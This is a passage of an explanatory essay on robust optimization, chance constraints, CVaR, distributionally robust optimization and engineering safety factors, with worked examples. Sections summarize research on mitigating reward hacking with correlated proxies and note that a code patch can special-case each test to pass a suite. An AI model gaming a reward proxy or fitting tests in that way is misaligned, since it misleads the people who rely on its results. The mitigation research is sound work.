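Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, which is close to the upper tail of a normal distribution beyond $(\Gamma-1)/\sqrt n$. These are the budgets that keep the probability of violation below 1%:

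| Uncertain coefficients | Γ, simple bound | Γ, sharper bound | Share of coefficients, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The share falls because independent errors partly cancel. If they aren't independent, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose a single operating-system update makes all 100 programs grow or shrink by the same fraction, and this common error is uniform between −1 and 1. A budget of 30.3 then fails whenever the error exceeds 0.303, which happens 35% of the time instead of less than 1%. When the common causes are known, Bertsimas and Sim apply the budget to the causes. With only one cause there is no cancellation to exploit, and a 1% guarantee requires nearly full protection. (Chance constraints work in the opposite direction, starting from an acceptable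 probability of failure.)

### An antenna that worked only on paper

In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) design an antenna from 40 concentric rings. Each ring has a fixed response to waves from each angle. The designer chooses a weight for each ring, and the antenna's response is the weighted sum. This response must lie between 0.9 and 1 for angles from 77° to 90°. The goal is to minimize the sidelobe level, which is the largest response between 0° and 70°. Linear programming finds weights with a sidelobe level of 0.018.

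No physical device reproduces a weight exactly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied each weight by its own random factor between 0.999 and 1.001 and repeated this 100 times. They did the same with errors of up to 2%, and compared the original design with two robust designs, both built for errors of 0.1%.

| Design | Sidelobe level, exact weights | With 0.1% errors | With 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
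| Nominal (no protection) | 0.018 | 97–536 | 2,469–11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.0653–0.0657 | 0.0657–0.0712 |
| Interval | 0.110 | 0.1095–0.1099 | 0.1077–0.1151 |

A failure this large requires very large nominal weights. No ring's own response can exceed π, so errors of 0.1% can produce a response of 536 only if the 40 weights average more than 4,000 in size. The nominal design reaches its tiny sidelobe level by making enormous terms cancel almost perfectly. In the robust counterparts, the margin grows with the size of the weights, so the optimization no longer favors such solutions.

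This also helps explain why both robust designs still worked with errors 20 times larger than those they were built for. With 2% errors, the ellipsoidal design exceeded its response limits slightly, by at most 0.009, while the interval design stayed within them. That was the interval design's only advantage, and its sidelobe level was about 70% higher.

Both robust designs have sidelobe levels well above the nominal 0.018, and the ellipsoidal design's is 3.6 times as high. I'd put little weight on that ratio, because nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018.

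### How common fragile optima are

To find out whether the antenna was an unusual case, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. They treated the coefficients of equality constraints, and any that were simple fractions, as exact. The remaining coefficients were numbers like −8.598819, which look like measurements and are unlikely to be known to seven digits.

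Random changes of 0.01% in those coefficients caused the optimal solution in 13 of the 90 problems to break at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In a problem called PILOT4, the worst combination of 0.01% errors caused a 450% violation of one constraint.

Solutions optimized to withstand errors of 0.1% never lost more than 1% of the objective value. Presumably these problems have many solutions that score almost as well as the optimum, and the fragile ones are easy to avoid once the optimization accounts for errors.

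### The price of robustness

Guarding against larger errors means giving up more value. Bertsimas and Sim tested their budget on a knapsack problem: picking from 200 items to maximize total value within a weight limit of 4,000. Each weight could be off by 10%. The best unprotected selection was worth 5,592.

| Protection | Bound on violation probability | Value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 25.5 | 4.19% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
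| Γ = 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| Γ = 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| Full (interval) | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Full protection treats every item as 10% heavier, which cuts the usable capacity by 9%. The value falls by less than 9% because the optimizer drops the items worth least for their weight. With $\Gamma=36.8$, the capacity held in reserve is at most 107 units, or 2.7% of the total.

The trade-off was worse for PILOT4. With errors of up to 2%, full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Accepting a violation bound of 2.3% reduced this loss only to 6.90%, and a bound of 50% still left a loss of 3.68%.

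Bertsimas and Sim attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. None has more than 29, and 21 of the 93 affected constraints have just one, so there is no other error to offset it. Even with 29, under the normal approximation, the budget must be about 13.5 to reduce the chance of violation to 1%. That covers nearly half the coefficients, and if those are the largest, the margin is close to that of full protection.

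Having few uncertain coefficients explains why accepting some risk improved PILOT4's objective so little, but not why full protection worsened it by 7.11%. That loss depends on the size of the errors and on how sharply the objective worsens as the solution moves away from the limits.

### A distillation column that can adjust

Some decisions can wait until the data are known. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025), Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues at the German applied mathematics institute Fraunhofer ITWM and the chemical company BASF use this to design a column that separates methanol from methyl formate. The size of the column and its heat exchangers must be fixed before construction, but operators can change the heating and the reflux (the share of condensed vapour that flows back into the column) at any time.

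Three quantities are uncertain: the load, the composition of the feed and a factor describing how the two liquids mix. Because the equations are nonlinear, there is no simple formula for the margin. Schwientek and colleagues instead require the design to work in 28 scenarios. Their algorithm solves the problem for a few scenarios, tests the resulting design on all 28, adds the scenarios in which the design fails worst and repeats. Six scenarios were enough to produce a design that works in all 28.

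They first took five nominal designs, meaning designs optimized for ordinary conditions, and let the operators adjust the settings. Depending on the design, 7 to 15 of the 28 scenarios had no setting that met the limits on purity, heating, cooling and vapour flow. The robust designs met these limits in every scenario. The table shows the range of costs across the best compromises between capital and operating cost, scaled so that the highest cost among the nominal designs is 1.

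| Design | Capital cost | Worst-case operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (ordinary conditions only) | 0.34–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Robust, operation adjustable | 0.39–0.97 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Robust, operation fixed | 0.50–0.74 | 1.25–1.46 |

Most of the cost of the fixed version therefore comes from committing too early. Schwientek and colleagues define the price of robustness as the extra operating cost under ordinary conditions, at comparable capital cost, after the operators have readjusted. This price was zero for the more expensive columns and positive for cheaper ones. The cheapest robust column needed 14% more capital than the cheapest nominal one.

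### Maximizing the margin itself

An engineer may know how much loss of performance is acceptable but not how large the errors will be. For such cases, Schwientek and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the loss and finding the largest uncertainty set that the design can withstand. They call this "inverse robustness".

A much older geometric idea removes the cap altogether. The *Chebyshev centre* of a region is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it, which makes it the point farthest from its nearest limit. For linear constraints $a_i\cdot x\le b_i$, finding it means solving

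$$\text{maximize } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i\cdot x+t\,\lVert a_i\rVert\le b_i\;\text{ for every } i.$$

Suppose the coefficients are exact but the solution $x$ has an error $u$ of length at most $t$. The largest possible value of $a_i\cdot(x+u)$ is then $a_i\cdot x+t\lVert a_i\rVert$. The added term $t\lVert a_i\rVert$ is the margin of a robust counterpart. Robust optimization fixes $t$ and maximizes the score, whereas the Chebyshev centre is the point that allows the largest $t$, regardless of score.

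Ignoring the score can greatly reduce it. For the server with a cache $x$ and a buffer $y$, throughput is 11 at the optimum (3, 1) but 5.9 at the Chebyshev centre, which is about (1.17, 1.17). Part of that loss comes from keeping $x$ and $y$ away from zero, although there is no need to guard against a small cache.

If we give up at most 5% of the objective, the best point is about (2.86, 0.94), which tolerates errors of length up to 0.144. Trimming both allocations by 5% tolerates errors up to 0.141. That guess is nearly optimal here, but we had to calculate the best point to know this.

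### Properties outside the model

All of these guarantees concern written constraints and errors in the chosen set. A margin can still affect other properties, as a variation on the server example shows. Suppose each gigabyte of cache may occupy up to 1.1 gigabytes of memory. The robust counterpart of the memory limit is $1.1x+y\le 4$, and the optimum moves from (3, 1) to (3, 0.7). Throughput falls by 5.5%, from 11 to 10.4.

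On an ordinary day the cache occupies 3 gigabytes and 0.3 gigabytes stay free. An engineer can now run a diagnostic tool that needs 0.25 gigabytes without stopping the server, which was impossible before. Nobody modelled ease of diagnosis, but it improves because the tool can use the memory reserved for cache growth. The benefit disappears on days when the cache grows.

Whether the server encrypts its traffic doesn't depend on free memory, so the margin has no effect on that.

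The buffer, however, has shrunk by 30%, because the whole reserve came out of the buffer, which adds less throughput per gigabyte than the cache does. If the buffer also holds requests during sudden bursts, and the throughput figure counts only steady traffic, the server will now drop requests sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described this competition for a shared budget, and here the margin is one more use of that budget.

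The distillation column shows the same effect on a larger scale. The robust designs with adjustable operation are about 12% wider than the nominal ones, and their heat exchangers are more than 25% larger. Capital cost is one of the two objectives, so the optimization accounts for the expense, but neither objective measures the emissions from making the extra steel.

In software, requiring robustness can even increase the drift that a reviewer dislikes. Requiring a function to work on malformed inputs as well as normal ones would justify much of the input validation in GPT-5.4's 60-line patch.

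There is also evidence that robust optimization helps against problems it did not model, mostly when they resemble the modelled ones. The antenna's tolerance of 2% errors is one example. In another, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis chose portfolios from ten assets using 300 months of returns. One method minimized the probability of a loss exactly, and three robust methods did so approximately. They then altered every return by up to 2%. After the change, at least one robust method beat the exact one at each level of expected return, and the budgeted method's results barely changed. This was a single random trial, though they describe it as typical.

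When a neglected property can be modelled, adding it to the uncertainty set is more reliable than hoping it will be protected as a side effect. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a truss, a frame of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A different load only 1% as strong could make its compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, 17 times as large as under the intended one. They then added small loads in all directions to the set. The new truss was only 0.24% less stiff under the main load, and its compliance stayed nearly the same under every load in the set.

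### When the score is uncertain

An uncertainty set can also contain possible true rewards, which extends the method to properties that nobody has listed. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the score as a proxy for a hidden true reward, which may depend on anything people care about. They assume only that the two have a correlation $r$ over the behaviour of a reference policy, such as a base model. Their method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst-case reward with that correlation.

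For a model that gives one answer per question, a short argument leads to their guarantee. Measure the proxy $P$ and the true reward in standard units under the base model. Any reward with correlation $r$ then has the form $rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$, where $E$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. If optimization raises the average of $P$ from 0 to $m$, the first part contributes $rm$. In the best-of-n calculation for jointly normal quantities, the remainder was independent of the score, so its average didn't move. Here it only has to be uncorrelated, and in the worst case it is low exactly where optimization has made outputs more common. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the damage:

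$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\; r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is the average squared density ratio under the base model, minus 1. For best-of-n it equals $n^2/(2n-1)-1$. With a normally distributed score, the guaranteed gains in standard deviations are:

| n | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 16 | −0.88 | 0.70 |
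| 100 | −4.42 | −0.60 |

A negative entry is a loss that the guarantee allows, not a predicted loss. If score and reward were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, best-of-100 would gain about 2.3 standard deviations. The gap between that and −0.60 shows that even a strong average correlation guarantees little when selection is intense.

In tests across five environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than policies from an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy. This is unsurprising because their method optimizes worst-case reward, but they also report higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. The guarantee depends on a value of $r$ that someone has to choose without seeing the true reward. It also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes produces, because the correlation doesn't limit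 how bad the true reward can be for anything else.

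## Chance constraints: accepting a small probability of failure

With the interval set, 100 programs sharing a server needed 10 gigabytes in reserve, enough for every program to grow by its maximum at once. If the programs vary independently, that almost never happens. With a *chance constraint*, the engineer instead decides how often the total may exceed the limit, and the optimizer looks for the best solution that exceeds it no more often than that.

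Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced the method for planning under uncertainty. For a linear constraint with uncertain coefficients $a$, a choice $x$ and an acceptable risk $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\Pr[\,a\cdot x> b\,]\le\varepsilon.$$

### From a probability to a margin

If the coefficients are jointly normal with mean $\bar a$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the sum $a\cdot x$ is normal too, with mean $\bar a\cdot x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}$. Let $z$ be the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. It is 2.33 for a risk of 1% and 3.72 for 0.01%. The sum lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean with probability $\varepsilon$, so the chance constraint holds exactly when

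$$\bar a\cdot x+z\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}\;\le\; b.$$

Nothing random remains in this formula, which is why Charnes and Cooper (1963) called such formulas "deterministic equivalents" in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*.

If the errors are independent with standard deviations $\sigma_j$, the second term becomes $z\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2x_j^2}$. For risks below 50%, this is the margin of an ellipsoidal robust constraint with $\Omega=z$ and standard deviations in place of half-widths. Accepting a 1% risk under normal errors gives the same solution as guarding against every error in an ellipsoid of radius 2.33. With 100 coefficients, the errors almost always lie outside that ellipsoid. The constraint still holds 99% of the time because it depends only on the errors' weighted sum, in which they largely cancel.

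The size of the margin depends heavily on what the engineer knows about the errors. Suppose the 100 programs need 1 gigabyte each on average. The first row of the table uses the normal formula. The other two use bounds from Bertsimas and colleagues, which are $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$ for independent, bounded errors and $1/(1+\Delta^2)$ for a margin of $\Delta$ standard deviations when only the mean and covariance are known.

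| What the engineer knows | Reserve for a 1% risk | Reserve for a 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each program's error is normal and independent, with standard deviation 0.1 GB | 2.33 GB | 3.72 GB |
| Each error is independent, averages zero and never exceeds 0.1 GB in size | 3.03 GB | 4.29 GB |
| The total has a standard deviation of 1 GB, and nothing else | 9.95 GB | 100 GB |

Cutting the risk a hundredfold takes only 1.39 gigabytes more if the errors are normal, but it requires doubling the server if only the mean and standard deviation are known. The 9.95 figure comes from a bad case in which the total jumps 9.95 gigabytes above its mean 1% of the time and otherwise stays just below it. This could happen if a rare bug made every program grow at the same time. An engineer who uses the first row has to be confident that no such bug exists.

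### Many constraints at once

A company with 100 such servers might allow each one a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. *Individual* chance constraints limit the probability of each failure separately, while a *joint* chance constraint, the subject of *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), limits the probability that anything fails.

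The simplest way to meet a joint limit is to divide it among the servers. The probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so a limit of 0.01% per server keeps the total at or below 1%. If errors are normally distributed, each server's reserve then rises from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations, or by 60%. When failures are independent, this reserve is barely larger than necessary. If all the servers fail together from one cause, though, a 1% risk on each is a 1% risk overall, and the extra reserve is unnecessary.

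### How large the failure is

A chance constraint limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, give an extreme example in which $x$ should be as small as possible. The constraint is nearly always $x \ge 0$, but with a probability of one in a million it is $x \ge 1{,}000{,}000$. Robust optimization gives $x = 1{,}000{,}000$. A chance constraint with a 1% risk permits $x = 0$, which is much smaller but misses by a million in the rare case. Calafiore and Campi use the example to show how much accepting a tiny risk can improve performance, but the size of the miss seems at least as important.

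*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes the size into account. It is the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If $L=a\cdot x-b$ is the amount by which the sum exceeds its limit, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_\nu\Bigl\{\nu+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[\max(L-\nu,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

As $\nu$ increases, the first term rises at rate 1 and the second falls at rate $\Pr[L>\nu]/\alpha$. These rates are equal when $L$ exceeds $\nu$ with probability $\alpha$, so the best $\nu$ is the threshold for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The second term adds their average excess over this threshold, which is never negative. If the CVaR is at most zero, the threshold is too, so the chance constraint with risk $\alpha$ holds.

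In the example from Calafiore and Campi, a CVaR limit with $\alpha=1\%$ gives $x=100$. The one-in-a-million case makes up a ten-thousandth of the worst 1%, so its requirement of 1,000,000 contributes 100 to the average over that 1%. This is more cautious than $x=0$, but a shortfall of 999,900 is still possible. For the server with normal errors, the reserve rises only from 2.33 to 2.67 gigabytes, because normal errors seldom go far past the threshold.

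CVaR also equals the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the original distribution does. Bertsimas and colleagues use this to turn a CVaR limit into a robust constraint. This formula also applies to drift from the base model, because best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as the base model does. The average of any property after best-of-n therefore can't be worse than its average over the worst $1/n$ of the base model's outputs, whatever the score rewards. If readability is normally distributed among the base model's patches, best-of-16 can lower its average by at most 1.97 standard deviations. A score that always preferred the less readable patch would lower it by 1.77.

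### Samples in place of a distribution

Problems with chance constraints are hard to solve exactly, except in special cases such as normally distributed errors. The set of permitted solutions can be nonconvex, with gaps or dents, even when the constraint is convex for every possible value of the uncertain data. In the portfolio test by Bertsimas and colleagues, computing eight exact solutions took 5.2 hours, while computing 600 robust approximations took under ten minutes.

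The *scenario approach* avoids both this difficulty and the need for a formula for the distribution. The engineer draws $N$ random samples of the data and finds the best solution that is valid for all of them. Calafiore and Campi proved that if the problem is convex with $d$ decision variables, the solution's probability of failing on new data is on average at most

$$\frac{d}{N+1},$$

whatever the distribution.

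The result follows from drawing one more sample and solving the problem with all $N+1$. In a convex problem, at most $d$ of the samples determine the solution, and removing any other leaves it unchanged. A solution found without the extra sample can therefore violate that sample's constraint only if the extra sample is one of those $d$. Since the samples are interchangeable, the probability of this is at most $d/(N+1)$.

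An unlucky draw can still give a solution much worse than this average. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, therefore bound the probability that the failure rate $V$ exceeds a chosen $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The calculation is easy with one variable. Suppose the engineer reserves the largest total demand seen in $N$ independent measurements. That reserve is too small for a 1% risk only if all the measurements missed the top 1% of demand, which has probability $0.99^N$. Making this probability less than one in 100,000 takes 1,146 measurements. If demand is normal, the largest of them is on average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Reserving memory without assuming normality therefore requires about one gigabyte more than the 2.33 needed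 with that assumption.

For ten variables and the same two targets, Campi and Garatti's bound requires 2,942 samples, while applying Markov's inequality to the earlier average would require about 100 million. Lowering the allowed failure rate to 0.1% raises Campi and Garatti's requirement to 29,513 samples, so keeping the risk very small takes a lot of data.

A test suite is also a sample of inputs, so a patch that passes it resembles a scenario solution. But the search for a patch isn't convex, and a program can contain a special case for every test, so no small $d$ limits how closely the patch can fit the tests. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed a version of the theory that doesn't require convexity.

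A simpler safeguard, which Calafiore and Campi also suggest for their own method, is to test the finished solution on fresh samples. A patch that fails on more than 1% of inputs has less than a one in 100,000 chance of passing 1,146 fresh random ones. This test works for any program, provided that nobody used the test inputs to choose the program and that they come from the same distribution as the real inputs.

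### When the distribution is an estimate

Engineers usually have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from data. With 20 observations of a normally distributed demand, a reserve set 2.33 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean fails about 1.7% of the time instead of the intended 1%. Optimization raises the failure rate further, through an effect called the optimizer's curse. If an optimizer has 20 observations of each of ten equally risky configurations and picks the one that appears to need the smallest reserve, it tends to pick one whose risk has been underestimated, and the failure rate rises to about 6%.

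The portfolio test shows a similar effect. On the original data, the probability of a loss was at most 2 or 3 percentage points lower with the exact method than with the better robust methods. When Bertsimas and colleagues changed each return by up to 1%, the exact method's probability of a loss rose by as much as 5 or 6 points.

*Distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO, deals with this by requiring a solution to work under every distribution in a set. For the 9.95-gigabyte reserve, the set contains all distributions with the given mean and standard deviation. Other sets allow for errors in the estimated mean and covariance, or contain every distribution within some distance of the observed data. A common choice is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. As with any uncertainty set, the engineer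 still has to choose its size.

### Limiting bad episodes in reinforcement learning

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning limit the average amount of unsafe behaviour, which can hide frequent failures. In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach goals without hitting obstacles. The limit was 15 time steps in collision per episode. A standard method kept the average near 15, as intended, but stayed within the limit in fewer than 70% of episodes.

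Li and colleagues instead required the robot to stay within the limit with a probability of 90% or 95%. Their method estimates the matching quantile of the cost from each batch of episodes. It raises the penalty on costly behaviour when the quantile is above 15 and lowers the penalty when the quantile is below 15. They compared the method with an earlier quantile method that assumes a particular shape for the cost distribution.

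| Task and target | Return, earlier method | Within limit | Return, new method | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| Fixed obstacles, 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| Random goals, 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| Random goals, 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| Moving obstacles, 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Moving obstacles, 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

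On the first two tasks, raising the target from 90% to 95% reduced the new method's return by 12% and 13%. The earlier method lost far more, partly because its assumed distribution led it to overshoot the target. The return also depends on how the penalty adjusts. Early in training, the quantile is several times the limit, so the penalty rises sharply and then falls slowly. Li and colleagues made it rise slowly and fall quickly. Without this change, the return at the 95% target was 10.3 instead of 14.2 with fixed obstacles, and 5.3 instead of 12.5 with random goals. Much of the loss that seemed to come from the safety limit therefore came from the training method. The new method also missed its target by one or two points in three of the six cases, so these rates are measured, not guaranteed.

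### Uncertain rewards in training from human preferences

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and a language model then trains to score well on it. DRO is a natural fit because the reward model is only an estimate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested DRO on a model with half a billion parameters. As a stand-in for human judgment, they used a second reward model that training had not optimized against. The best improvement was 1.20 with the standard training algorithm PPO, 1.27 with GRPO and only 0.79 with DRO.

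The mathematics explains why DRO did so badly. Let $\hat r_i$ be the estimated reward of answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability, and suppose the errors in the rewards can add up to at most $\delta$ in size. The worst case puts the whole error on the most likely answer, so DRO maximizes

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

The penalty depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which answer has the highest reward. With two answers scoring 1 and 0 and $\delta=1.5$, the best choice is to give each a probability of one half, which ignores the reward model's scores.

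Wang and colleagues propose to minimize *regret* instead, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same possible reward. A reward error that would make every policy look bad adds no regret. In the two-answer example, this method puts 83% of the probability on the higher-scoring answer. In the experiment, it reached 1.43, the best result of the methods tested. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to help calibrate the size of the uncertainty set and tune other settings, so a practical application would need human judgments or something equally good for that step.

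Neither version is designed to preserve the habits of the base model. As $\delta$ grows, the regret solution approaches equal probability for every possible answer, most of which would be nonsense. At its best point, the trained model was about 32 nats from its starting point, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Only a single overall reward was reported, so we can't tell from it what happened to individual properties such as length or tone.

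RLHF can use CVaR more directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training can maximize the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses instead of all responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this did better than standard RLHF at changing the sentiment of text and reducing toxicity. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, rose slightly, probably because the training made larger changes to meet its targets. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of harm instead of its average, and reports greater robustness to safety violations with competitive helpfulness.

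### Which failures the optimizer accepts

A chance constraint requires a limit on some quantity and a credible probability distribution for the errors in that quantity. Memory use and running time often have both. Readability has no agreed limit, and vulnerability to attack has no credible distribution because an attacker chooses the inputs and will look for the 1% of inputs on which the program fails.

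Even for a suitable quantity, the limit covers only the total number of failures, and the optimizer can concentrate them wherever that most improves the score. For example, a web service might have to answer 99% of requests within two seconds. If 1% of its requests come from people on slow rural connections, and those are the most expensive to speed up, the best-scoring design may leave all of them slow. The service would then meet its target but be unusable for those people. A separate limit for rural users would prevent this, but someone would first have to realize it was needed.

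## Safety factors in engineering

A *safety factor* can be used without the set of possible errors that robust optimization requires or the probabilities that a chance constraint requires. The engineer estimates the largest load that a structure will meet and makes it strong enough to carry a chosen multiple of that load. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which is calculated to carry twice the largest load it will meet in practice. If that load is 100 tonnes, the bridge can carry 200 tonnes by calculation and has a margin of 100 tonnes.

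Builders had long added extra strength to structures, but explicit safety factors date from the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, trace the factor of 1.5 for American aircraft to the early 1930s. The Air Corps made it a rule because aircraft with about that much reserve strength were flying safely, not because anyone had derived it from a theory. US regulations still require it.

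### Partial factors

Some loads and materials are less predictable than others, so modern building codes replace the single factor with several *partial factors*. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, describe how this works. The engineer starts from *characteristic values*, which are deliberately high for a load ($e_k$) and low for a strength ($r_k$). The load is then multiplied by one factor and the strength divided by another, and the design must satisfy

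$$\gamma_F\,e_k\;\le\;\frac{r_k}{\gamma_M}.$$

The Eurocodes, the European design standards, use load factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable loads such as snow. Suppose a roof beam carries a permanent load of 40 and a snow load of 20. The design load is 1.35 × 40 + 1.5 × 20 = 84. Timber has a strength factor of 1.3, so a timber beam needs a characteristic strength of at least 1.3 × 84 ≈ 109.

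The factor for steel is only 1.0, so a steel beam needs 84. Steel can have a lower factor because its strength rarely falls below the characteristic value. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) reports that only about one piece of steel in 10,000 is weaker than that value, compared with one piece of timber in 20.

### The reliability index

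A safety factor doesn't determine how often a structure will fail, because that also depends on how much the load and the strength vary. Let the strength $R$ and the load $E$ be independent and normally distributed, with means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_E$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_E$. The structure fails when $R-E$ is negative. This difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_R-\mu_E$ and variance $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2$. The *reliability index* is the number of standard deviations between its mean and zero:

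$$\beta=\frac{\mu_R-\mu_E}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2}},\qquad \Pr[\text{failure}]=\Phi(-\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight on a KL penalty, which has the same symbol.)

The following designs all face a mean load of 100, and their strength varies by 10%. The safety factor is mean strength divided by mean load.

| Mean strength | Factor | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Reliability index | Probability of failure |
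|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 15 | 20 | 50 / 25 = 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 50 / 15.8 = 3.2 | 0.08% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 | 100 / 28.3 = 3.5 | 0.02% |

Two of the designs have a factor of 1.5, but the one with the more variable load fails 29 times as often.

*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) explains how an engineer can also work backwards from a desired index to partial factors. If the design with a mean strength of 200 fails, its strength and load are most likely both near 150, since each is then 2.5 standard deviations from its mean. A code can therefore choose partial factors that bring both values to 150. The strength that 95% of such structures exceed is 167, and dividing it by 1.11 gives 150. Multiplying the mean load by 1.5 also gives 150. An engineer who applies these two factors gets a design with an index of 3.5 without calculating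 any probabilities.

The Eurocodes' standard target is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, or about seven failures in 100,000 structures. The target rises to 4.3 where a failure would have severe consequences and falls to 3.3 where the consequences would be minor.

### What a factor guards against

Hansson lists five sources of failure that engineers use safety factors to guard against:

- loads higher than expected
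- materials worse than expected
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- a failure mechanism that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

A probability distribution can often describe how loads and materials vary. The other three are gaps in knowledge, which can seldom be given meaningful probabilities.

Even ordinary variability is hard to describe at the extremes, which is where failures happen. Hansson notes that test data often can't distinguish a gamma distribution from a lognormal one. For beams with a mean strength of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, the weakest 5% fall below 126.2 under a gamma distribution and 126.7 under a lognormal one, a difference few test programmes could detect. But about eight beams in 100,000 are weaker than 100 under the gamma distribution, compared with three under the lognormal.

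Gaps in knowledge are a deeper problem because it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a ship whose designers can show that it is almost certain never to sink. By their figures, lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should still install them, because the figures may be wrong, with disastrous results. Lifeboats are a separate barrier rather than a safety factor, but both protect against errors in the calculation.

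In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that probabilistic design should complement safety factors rather than replace them. They consider it especially useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for probabilistic design to give an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain essential for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

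Toxicologists use safety factors without knowing those probabilities. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes how regulators set acceptable daily intakes of food additives by taking a dose that did animals no harm and dividing it by 100. They now usually explain this as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans. Nobody knows exactly how much the division reduces the risk, because the effects of very low doses are unknown.

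Zipay and colleagues, who worked on spacecraft structures at NASA, do not accept Hansson's list. They want the aircraft safety factor reserved for loads beyond the design limit, the bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They insist that it does not cover faulty analysis, manufacturing mistakes or variation in materials, which has its own statistical allowance. If the factor happens to save a badly made part, they call that "serendipitous".

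If an analysis overstates a structure's strength by 20%, a nominal safety factor of 1.5 is actually 1.25. The structure will probably survive the mistake, but it has only half the intended reserve left for a violent gust. Engineers who rely on the factor to cover poor work therefore use up protection they may need for something else.

### The case for designing to a probability

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argued that a single value for a safety factor has no engineering significance, because the ratio of strength to load is a random quantity. It proposed replacing the factor with the probability of failure.

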